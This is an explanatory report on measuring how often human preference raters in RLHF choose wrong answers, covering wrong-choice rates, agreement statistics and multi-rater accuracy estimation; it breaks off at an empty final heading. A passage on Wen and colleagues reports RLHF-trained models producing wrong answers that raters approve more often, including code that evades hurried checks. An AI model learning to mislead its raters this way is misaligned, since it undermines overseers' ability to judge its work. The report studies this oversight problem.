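# How often human preference raters are fooled on hard tasks, and how the rate can be measured

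## Preference labels and what it means for a rater to be fooled

To train and rank language models, developers rely on people to compare answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. This recorded choice is called a preference label. The rater can usually see which answer to an easy question is right, but when the task involves a long program, a proof or a point of law, the rater may lack the knowledge and time to check, and may pick a wrong answer that looks right. The measured rate of such mistakes depends a good deal on what one counts, and two error rates that sound alike can differ by a factor of two for the same rater.

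### How developers collect and use labels

Preference labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, the developer collects preference labels and fits a reward model to them. This second network reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. Human raters take part only in the second step. Their mistakes reach the finished model through the reward model, which can repeat them on prompts that no rater saw.

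*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. Raters could also mark two clips as equal or as impossible to compare. The researchers turned these choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)).

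Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same rule to text when they built InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair the training loss is −log σ(s_winner − s_loser), where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a label doesn't show whether either answer is good in absolute terms. This matters later for pairs in which both answers are wrong.

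Rating protocols vary. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but could not use language models. Raters for the science subset needed a degree in a relevant subject, and those for the code subset needed experience in software engineering. This makes them expert raters, meaning people the organisers chose for their training or experience in the subject of the prompt. Crowd raters are paid or volunteer raters without that qualification.

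The time raters have also varies. A few seconds may be enough to judge a clip of a robot but not a program. In an experiment on rater error, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and ten minutes for a program. Raters would presumably have done better on both tasks if they had been given several hours.

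Much of what a rater records is discarded before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Wang and colleagues removed every pair that even one rater had marked "neither response is valid". This last filter removes some pairs of bad answers, but only when a rater noticed they were bad.

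It is hard to say how much all this matters for the newest models. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert says the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also notes that in mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically by making a correct answer the winner and an incorrect one the loser. Human error should have the most influence on tasks where answers can't be checked this way.

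### Preference and correctness

A rater can rank a wrong answer first without making a mistake. Suppose one answer explains a calculation clearly but has an error in the last decimal, while the other is exact and unreadable. The rater may notice the error and still prefer the clear answer.

A rater can prefer the less accurate answer without being fooled, and some instructions ask for this. In the guidelines for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness, but that an answer should win if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. When collecting training data, they put helpfulness first. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, advised raters to follow their own judgment and preference. Wang and colleagues asked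 code raters to consider, in addition to the general guidelines, whether the code followed an established style and had enough comments. A well-commented program with a rare bug could therefore beat an uncommented correct one without the rater being fooled.

An audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used the opposite design. Raters saw the reference answer next to the two candidates. They had to judge correctness first and consider length and fluency only if the answers were otherwise tied, and they could choose "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". Under those rules, choosing the less correct answer is fairly clearly an error.

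In the rest of this report, a rater counts as fooled when they are trying to pick the correct answer but pick a wrong one because something about it makes it look right. Anthropic's data contain a small, clear example. The researchers told their crowd raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward helpful and honest answers, though they did not expect much fact-checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The raters probably did not click the links, and an answer with a link looks better sourced than one without. It seems unlikely that they were deliberately trading accuracy for clarity.

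Experiments may therefore understate how often raters choose wrong answers in practice. To measure error, an experimenter has to tell raters to look for the correct answer, and they may then choose wrong answers less often than they would if asked the looser question "which do you prefer?"

### Both right, mixed, both wrong

Suppose each answer to a prompt is either correct or incorrect and has a gold label, which is the verdict treated as true when raters are scored. Gold labels may come from tests, a known answer or careful experts. Both answers are correct in a share r of pairs, exactly one is correct in a share d, and both are incorrect in a share b, with r + d + b = 1. Pairs with exactly one correct answer are called mixed pairs.

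A rater can choose the wrong answer over the right one only on a mixed pair, which has one of each. The wrong-choice rate e is the share of mixed pairs on which the rater prefers the wrong answer.

- The share of all labels that put a wrong answer above a correct one is d·e.
- The share of all labels whose winner is wrong is d·e + b, since on a both-wrong pair any winner is wrong.

Suppose that each answer is correct half the time, independently of the other, and that e = 0.2. Then r = 0.25, d = 0.5 and b = 0.25. In this case, 10% of labels rank a wrong answer above a right one (0.5 × 0.2), and 35% have a wrong winner (0.10 + 0.25). A perfect rater (e = 0) would never rank a wrong answer above a right one, but 25% of labels would still have a wrong winner because both answers are wrong. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and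 that sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, because some prompts are easier for the model than others. The table holds e at 0.2 and varies only the answers.

| Answers | r | d | b | Wrong above right, d·e | Winner wrong, d·e + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, independently | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
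| Right nine times in ten, independently | 81% | 18% | 1% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Half the prompts easy (90% right), half hard (10% right) | 41% | 18% | 41% | 3.6% | 44.6% |

The first and third rows have the same overall accuracy, 50%, and the second and third have the same share of mixed pairs, yet the share of labels with a wrong winner ranges from under 5% to almost 45%. In practice, e would also change, presumably rising on the hard prompts, so the table understates how much this share depends on the mix of questions.

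Which of the two quantities matters depends on how a developer uses the labels. The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a label on a pair of wrong answers can teach the reward model to prefer whatever else set the winner apart, but not to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Such a label is useful if the winner made a smaller error, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs of this kind. If the winner only had tidier formatting, the label rewards formatting. A label that ranks a wrong answer above a right one is worse, since it directly trains the reward model against correctness. But for a developer who trains a model to imitate the winning answers, the quantity to worry about is d·e + b, because the model learns from the winner's text itself.

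### Guessing and being fooled

Even when the instructions ask for the correct answer, a wrong choice may come from plain ignorance. A simple model separates the possibilities. On a mixed pair the rater recognises the right answer with probability k, and then chooses it. Otherwise, with probability 1 − k, the rater does not know, and picks the wrong answer with probability g. The wrong-choice rate is then

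e = (1 − k)g.

If g = 0.5, the rater guesses at random when they don't know which answer is right. If g is above 0.5, appearances favour the wrong answer, and the rater is being fooled in the strict sense. If g is below 0.5, appearances favour the right answer, perhaps because it sounds more assured.

We can't tell which of these holds from a single measured value of e. For example, a rater who recognises the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses has k = 0.4 and g = 0.5, so e = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A rater who recognises it 60% of the time but chooses the wrong answer in 75% of the remaining cases has k = 0.6 and g = 0.75, so e = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Any k from 0 to 0.7 can give e = 0.3 with a suitable g.

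The problem gets worse if the instructions let raters consider more than correctness. Let t be the probability that a rater who recognises the right answer still chooses the other one, for example because it is clearer. Then e = kt + (1 − k)g. With k = 0.8, t = 0.25 and g = 0.5, e is again 0.3, even though the rater recognises the right answer 80% of the time.

The difference between guessing and being fooled matters for training, even though a wrong label is equally wrong either way, because guessing adds noise without favouring either answer. Christiano and colleagues included pure guessing in their fitting procedure. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, because people keep making some errors even when the difference between two clips is extreme. This amounts to assuming g = 0.5. In the second case above, the labels on the pairs where the rater was lost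 favour the wrong answer three to one. If those pairs share a feature that a reward model can detect, such as being about long programs, the model can learn to prefer the wrong kind of answer for long programs. More labels of the same sort would reinforce that error.

Error above chance is one of two kinds of extra evidence that can distinguish ignorance from the effect of appearance. Since 1 − k is at most 1, the wrong-choice rate e can never exceed g. If the rater was trying to choose correctly, a wrong-choice rate above 50% therefore implies that g is above 50%, whatever the rater knew. A lower rate doesn't rule out g above 50%. A dataset with an overall rate of 30% may include a group of questions on which raters do worse than chance, and averaging over easy and hard items tends to hide such a group. The experimenter has to define the group before looking at the labels, because in any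 large set a few items will come out above 50% by luck.

The other is a comparison that keeps the prompt and the correct answer fixed but replaces the wrong answer with one that contains the same error in plainer or clumsier form. A rater who was guessing will choose the new answer about as often as before, but a rater who was going by appearance will choose it less. This effect of presentation on e could come through k as well as g, since polish may also hide a flaw that the rater would otherwise have spotted.

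Wen and colleagues ran something close to this test, with answers judged one at a time. They compared a model before and after RLHF on the same questions, and counted only questions that both versions got wrong, so that a difference in approval could not come from a difference in accuracy. Raters approved wrong answers more often after RLHF. The match is imperfect because two wrong answers to the same question can contain different errors. After RLHF, the programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, and its programs were less readable. A wrong answer can therefore look right because it passes the checks a hurried person makes, not only because it reads well.

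### Why the false positive rate is a different quantity

Many experiments show raters a single answer and ask whether it is correct. They report a false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. This rate can't be compared with the wrong-choice rate from studies where raters choose between two answers.

The main reason is that a person who judges a single answer has to set a threshold for how convincing it must be. *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022) describes the same problem in experiments on seeing faint flashes of light. In a yes/no task, each subject sets their own standard, anywhere from strict to loose, whereas a forced choice between two intervals makes the subject compare them directly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. If a model is right on 90% of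 questions, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%. If forced to choose within mixed pairs, the same rater would have to pick at random and would score e = 0.5.

A rater's error rate when comparing two answers can differ widely from their false positive rate when judging single answers. Suppose a rater's impressions of how plausible answers are follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for wrong answers and mean 1 for correct ones, both with standard deviation 1. Shown one of each, the rater picks the one that seems more plausible and is wrong about 24% of the time. When the same rater judges single answers, the false positive rate depends on how plausible an answer must seem to be accepted, even though the rater's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same. If the rater accepts anything above 0, the false positive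 rate is 50% and 84% of correct answers are accepted. If the threshold is 1, the false positive rate drops to 16%, but the rater rejects half the correct answers.

The probability e of picking the wrong answer from a pair is exactly related to the false positive rate through the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the false positive rate as the bar for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains, for observers of medical images, that someone who scores two images and picks the one with the higher score is correct with a probability equal to the area under that curve. For a rater who chooses between answers this way, 1 − e is the whole area, while a false positive rate describes one point on the curve. To convert between them, a study would also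 have to report how many correct answers its raters rejected, and preferably how confident the raters were. Wen and colleagues collected confidence in five steps from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Counting 50% as acceptance too would have given higher false positive rates from the same judgments.

Even the area only roughly relates pairwise judgments to judgments of single answers, because a pair gives the rater extra information. If two programs return different outputs, at least one must be wrong, and the rater can look for the error at the line where they diverge. Mixed pairs also come only from prompts on which at least one answer was correct, whereas a false positive rate includes prompts on which the model always fails.

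## What agreement between raters shows about their errors

Measuring a wrong-choice rate requires gold labels, which most preference datasets don't have. Some datasets do have two or more labels on the same pair. Two raters who choose differently on a mixed pair can't both be right, so their disagreement is evidence of error. Papers on preference data therefore often report how well their raters agreed. However, 73% agreement doesn't imply that 73% of the labels are correct.

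### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters who don't read the answers at all will still agree some of the time, so statisticians correct for chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement A with C, the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

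Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were reassigned at random. It can handle any number of raters, including those who labelled only some of the items. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

In the table below, two raters compare the same 100 pairs. They agree on 80 pairs in both columns, but in the second column they nearly always choose the first answer.

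| | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first answer | 40 | 78 |
| Both choose the second answer | 40 | 2 |
| Only rater 1 chooses the first answer | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 chooses the first answer | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |

In the lopsided column, each rater chooses the first answer 88 times. By chance, they would both choose it on 77.4% of pairs (0.88²) and both reject it on 1.4% (0.12²), so the observed 80% agreement is barely above the roughly 79% expected by chance.

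Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern in real data, though they studied the coding of political texts, not preference labels. All three separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Four of the studies had fewer than 14% positive labels, and in those four, percent agreement was above 85% while alpha was below 0.45.

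Preference labels are less prone to this problem. If the order of the two answers is random, each position should win about half the time, so C is close to 50% and kappa is close to 2A − 1. Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46.

Many preference datasets record the strength of a preference as well as its direction, and their papers report agreement as a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. This can hide disagreements about which answer is better, which matter most here. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a six-step scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, where negative numbers favour the first answer. Two raters who choose −1 and 1 prefer different answers, and two who choose −3 and −1 prefer the same one, but both disagreements have a size of two and so receive the same penalty. A weighted kappa of 0.8 therefore can't be converted into the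 share of pairs on which raters preferred the same answer.

### Published figures

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers hired contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained them on a shared set of comparisons, and dismissed the lowest performers. The contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

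Ouyang and colleagues reported nearly the same agreement rate for InstructGPT, 72.6%, among the contractors who produced the training data, who had passed a screening test. A second group from the same vendors, whom the researchers had not screened, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd raters on roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers called this agreement poor. They had chosen the raters mainly for the quality of their writing because they expected good writers to be good judges too.

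Later datasets mostly report weighted kappa. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 US raters score single answers from 0 to 4. They excluded prompts containing code because the raters lacked the expertise to judge them. MultiPref has four labels on each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from ordinary crowd workers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated agreement for MultiPref from all the individual labels.

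| Source | Raters | Agreement | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Trained contractors | 72% | Left out |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | The researchers | 73 ± 4% | Left out |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Not stated with the figure |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors | 77.3 ± 1.3% | Not stated with the figure |
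| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Crowd raters against researchers | about 63% | Dataset omits ties and the weakest preferences |
| *HelpSteer2* | Crowd raters | weighted κ 0.79 | Separate scores for each answer |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Experts for science and code, others for general prompts | weighted κ 0.89 | No tie option |
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | Two crowd and two expert raters | weighted κ 0.27 | Raters could choose a tie |

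The way ties are counted can by itself change the agreement rate substantially. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They choose the same answer on 50 and opposite answers on 15, both call a tie on 10, and only one calls a tie on the other 25. If a tie counts as a third label, they agree on 60% of pairs. If the researcher drops every pair with a tie, they agree on 50 out of 65, or 77%. An intermediate rule, which gives half a point when only one rater calls a tie, would yield 72.5%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an evaluation of instruction-following models, used this rule and reported 0.72 on 119 pairs. The choice of rule matters for real data too, since about 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*.

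Filtering has an even larger effect. In *HelpSteer2*, the weighted kappa for correctness scores rose from 0.472 to 0.715 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.793 after they also dropped the samples on which raters still differed widely about helpfulness. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all the ratings.

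Agreement after such a filter is hard to interpret. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three of their labels would match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce 100% agreement even though the labels contain no information. The actual filter inflates agreement less than this, because the scales have more than two steps and many items had only three or four raters. But some of the rise in kappa still comes from selecting similar labels rather than from better judgment.

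The same caution applies to the rare figures that separate agreement by subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. But the researchers again kept the three most similar labels and removed pairs with large disagreements. A subject on which raters disagreed more would have lost more of its labels, and its kappa might still have come out near 0.9. The similar kappas therefore don't show that experts judge code as reliably as other raters judge everyday questions.

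Percent agreement varies with the task when researchers do not alter the labels. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four raters with at least a bachelor's degree compared each pair of answers. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In the summarisation data, it ranged from about 65% when the least proficient contractors compared two outputs of the same trained model to about 85% when the most proficient contractors made the easiest comparisons.

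Few researchers can repeat such calculations on other people's data. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of crowd and expert labels, had to abandon two datasets. PRISM assigns each conversation to a single participant, so no two people rate the same item, and the standard release of HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate does imply an accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a right choice, that each of two raters makes it with probability a, and that their errors are independent. With only two options, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

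A = a² + (1 − a)².

This is a quadratic equation in a, and if the raters do better than chance its solution is

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For A = 0.73, the square root is about 0.68 and a is about 0.84. For A = 0.63, a is about 0.75. An agreement rate of 73% would therefore correspond to an error rate of 16%, well below the 27% of pairs on which the raters disagree, because each disagreement involves only one wrong label. The four-point margin of sampling error on the OpenAI researchers' 73% gives a range of 81% to 87% for their accuracy.

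The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root. Raters who are right only 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs. Choosing between 84% and 16% therefore requires evidence from outside the agreement data. The choice is easy for most tasks, but it may not be for a group of questions that mislead people.

The formula also assumes that both raters are equally good. If their accuracies are a and b, the general relation is

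2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Anthropic's 63% compares researchers with crowd raters, and the two groups probably differ in accuracy. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowd raters' accuracy would be about 66%, rather than the 75% implied by assuming both groups are equally accurate. In the summarisation data, the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The same relation therefore puts the contractors' accuracy at 90% and that of the researchers, who defined the task, at only 84%. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this difference. But the researchers had trained the contractors to match their own judgments and had retained them partly for doing so, so the two groups' errors are unlikely to be independent.

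Even where the formula works, 1 − a is not the wrong-choice rate e, because the agreement figures cover all pairs and e covers only mixed pairs. Suppose half the pairs are mixed and overall agreement is 73%. If raters agree on 60% of the other pairs, where the choice is mostly a matter of taste, they agree on 86% of the mixed ones, and e is about 8%. If they agree on 80% of the other pairs, perhaps because one answer is usually much better written, they agree on only 66% of the mixed ones, and e is about 22%.

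### Shared errors

The most damaging assumption is that raters err independently. Shared errors are mistakes that different raters tend to make on the same items because the same feature misleads them. Suppose that raters who never confer each choose correctly 90% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer looks better.

Two raters agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on an ordinary item and 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 on a misleading one. Overall agreement is therefore 82%, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. The true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so 26% of the labels are wrong, rather than the 10% the formula implies.

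A researcher who inspected the items with the most disagreement would not find the misleading fifth, because raters disagree no more often there than elsewhere. If raters had instead guessed at random on that fifth, agreement there would have fallen to 50% and overall agreement to about 76%. The formula would then return 86% against a true accuracy of 82%, a much smaller gap. Disagreement can thus reveal questions that are too hard for the raters, but not questions on which nearly all of them choose the same wrong answer.

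Adding raters from the same pool helps little. In the example, a majority vote of three raises accuracy from 74% to about 78%, and a very large panel would approach 80%, since it would be right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one. In the summarisation data, taking the most common label of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% predicted if errors are independent and both groups are right about 83% of the time. But the match is weak evidence against shared errors, because it would also occur if the same summaries fooled both groups.

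Agreement between raters sets a minimum for their average error rate even if their errors aren't independent. When two raters disagree about a pair with one right choice, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they agree on 73% of pairs, that minimum is 13.5%. Agreement doesn't give a useful upper bound, because both raters could be wrong every time they agree.

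The lower limit on the error rate is slightly higher if a project draws both raters at random from one pool and they work separately. For each item, let p be the share of the pool that would choose correctly. Two random raters agree on that item with probability p² + (1 − p)², so if A is the overall agreement rate, the average of (2p − 1)² over all items is 2A − 1. The average of 2p − 1 can't exceed the square root of that, so average accuracy can't exceed (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. The pool reaches this maximum only if every item is equally hard. Agreement of 73% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 16% to 84%.

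Some items are harder than others. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 language models' labels for political texts with those of one human coder at a time, and sorted the texts by whether the other two coders agreed. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, the models matched the remaining coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. Crowd workers also disagreed more on texts that had divided the three coders. The same texts were therefore hard for different raters, which is enough to make the formula too optimistic, but the study can't show whether the raters made the same errors, because it had no gold labels and many of the contested texts may have had no single right label.

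Discussion can also raise agreement between raters, but the rise doesn't show that they became more accurate. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. The formula would convert 95% agreement into 97% accuracy, but it doesn't apply here because people who have persuaded each other no longer make independent errors. The researchers may have caught real mistakes, or they may have gone along with one confident colleague.

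Reward models seem to learn what raters have in common. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels they had trained on. They had evidently learned little that was specific to individual raters, so a reward model would probably also learn a weakness that most raters share.

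Anthropic's tests include a possible example. Its preference models, which serve as reward models, were confidently wrong on three test comparisons. In each, the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In the worst case, the models scored a detailed account of US presidential elections that contained subtle errors much higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers had written the bad answer, so the models may have failed because it differed from the model-written text they had trained on, rather than because they had learned from crowd raters to score such answers highly.

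### Disagreement that is not error

The discussion so far has assumed that every pair has a right choice. Many don't, and counting disagreement on those pairs as error overstates the error rate. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had preferred different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. These shares don't show why the raters disagreed, because errors alone could produce this much disagreement. Four raters who each chose correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would fail to be unanimous on half of all pairs. To find the causes, the researchers read 100 of the pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check that they could apply the list consistently.

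| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
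| Factual errors, invented content or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not rater error. If so, the error rate that the formula implies is much too high for everyday prompts. If raters disagree on 27% of the pairs in a dataset and errors play a part in 14% to 24% of those disagreements, then errors contribute to disagreement on only about 4% to 6% of all pairs. One of the two raters is wrong in each of these cases, so these disagreements account for wrong answers in about 2% to 3% of all labels.

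The last row of the table still doesn't estimate how often raters are fooled. The researchers selected pairs on which raters disagreed, so a wrong answer that fooled all of them could not enter the sample. The researchers could also count only the errors they noticed, and they may have missed flaws that the raters missed. The samples are small, and neither dataset concentrates on hard questions. On difficult proofs or programs, errors would presumably cause a larger share of the disagreement, and there would presumably be more unanimous mistakes, which this method can't detect.

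In two studies, raters agreed more under different instructions, though they had learned nothing new about the subject. This supports the view that some disagreement comes from the question and not from careless raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their coding tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and the same three coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were relabelling texts they had seen before, which may account for some of the gain.

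Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that some labels may not express a settled preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They suggest that some raters respond only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever feature is most noticeable, or interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from other raters.

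The paper's evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These data concern values and harm, not correctness, so the 18.6% is not an error rate for factual or technical labels. The paper accepts that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

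Their account of constructed preferences may nevertheless apply to hard technical questions, where a rater who can't check the answers may go by length or a confident tone. One of their proposed tests, showing the same rater the same item again in a later session, could help distinguish guessing from being fooled. If the rater has forgotten the item, someone who guesses will repeat their choice about half the time, while someone who always goes by length will repeat it almost every time. A rater who knows the right answer will repeat it just as often, so the test can't separate knowledge from a consistent mistake.

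## Estimating error rates when the right answer is unknown

The agreement rate between two raters gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. To solve it, a researcher has to assume that the raters are equally accurate or already know one rater's accuracy. If a third rater labels the same pairs, the three agreement rates give three equations for three accuracies, and the researcher no longer needs that assumption or prior knowledge.

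### Three raters

Suppose, as before, that every pair has a right choice and that the raters' errors are independent, and let rater i choose correctly with probability a_i whichever answer comes first. Raters i and j then agree at a rate A_ij = a_i·a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j). Doubling both sides, subtracting 1 and factorising gives the relation already used for two unequal raters:

2A_ij − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

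Let c_i = 2a_i − 1, where a_i is rater i's accuracy, so c_i is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is never wrong. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 68%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.36 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.72, so c₁ is about 0.85 and a₁ about 0.92. Similarly, c₂² = 0.32 and c₃² = 0.18, so a₂ is about 0.78 and a₃ about 0.71.

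Setting all three c's negative fits the data equally well and gives accuracies of 0.08, 0.22 and 0.29. As with two raters, the researcher has to assume that the raters mostly do better than chance.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) proves that two methods of this general kind converge on the true accuracies as the number of items grows, if the errors are independent. The estimates can be poor with few items. On 500 pairs, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about two points. If raters 2 and 3 happened to agree on 58% of the pairs instead, c₁² would be 1.08 and rater 1's estimated accuracy would be 102%. The formula divides by 2A − 1, which is close to zero when agreement is close to 50%, which is most likely on hard questions.

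The formula also assumes symmetric errors. A rater with a habit of choosing the first answer is more accurate when the first answer is right. If two such raters are right 90% of the time when the first answer is right and 70% of the time when the second is, they agree on 70% of pairs, and treating them as equally good gives an accuracy of 82% when the truth is 80%. That is a small error, and three raters supply enough information to remove it. Let μ be the share of pairs on which the first answer is right, and let δ_j be the difference between rater j's probability of choosing the first answer when it is right and when it is wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) derives the covariance C_jk between two raters' labels and the corresponding three-way moment T:

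C_jk = μ(1 − μ)δ_jδ_k and T = μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ)δ₁δ₂δ₃.

The δ's cancel in the ratio T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃), leaving (1 − 2μ)² / (μ(1 − μ)). If we again assume that the raters beat chance, the labels therefore determine μ, and we can then use μ to calculate two error rates for each rater.

At least three raters are needed because with fewer, the unknowns outnumber the independent frequencies available to estimate them, as Walter and Irwig (1988) explain for medical tests in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. With R raters, there are 2R error rates and one prevalence to estimate, and the possible combinations of yes/no labels supply 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. Two raters therefore give five unknowns and three frequencies, while three raters give seven of each.

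In the worked example, three radiologists separately read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men marked as affected | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Affected men missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error of the share missed | 11.2 points | 17.1 points | 11.9 points |
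| Share missed, using majority opinion | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The standard errors are large because only about 90 of the men had the condition. The estimates based on majority opinion are lower because a man with the condition counts as healthy if two readers missed it. Reader 2 looks the weakest, but Walter and Irwig note that the same figures could arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes.

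### The Dawid–Skene model

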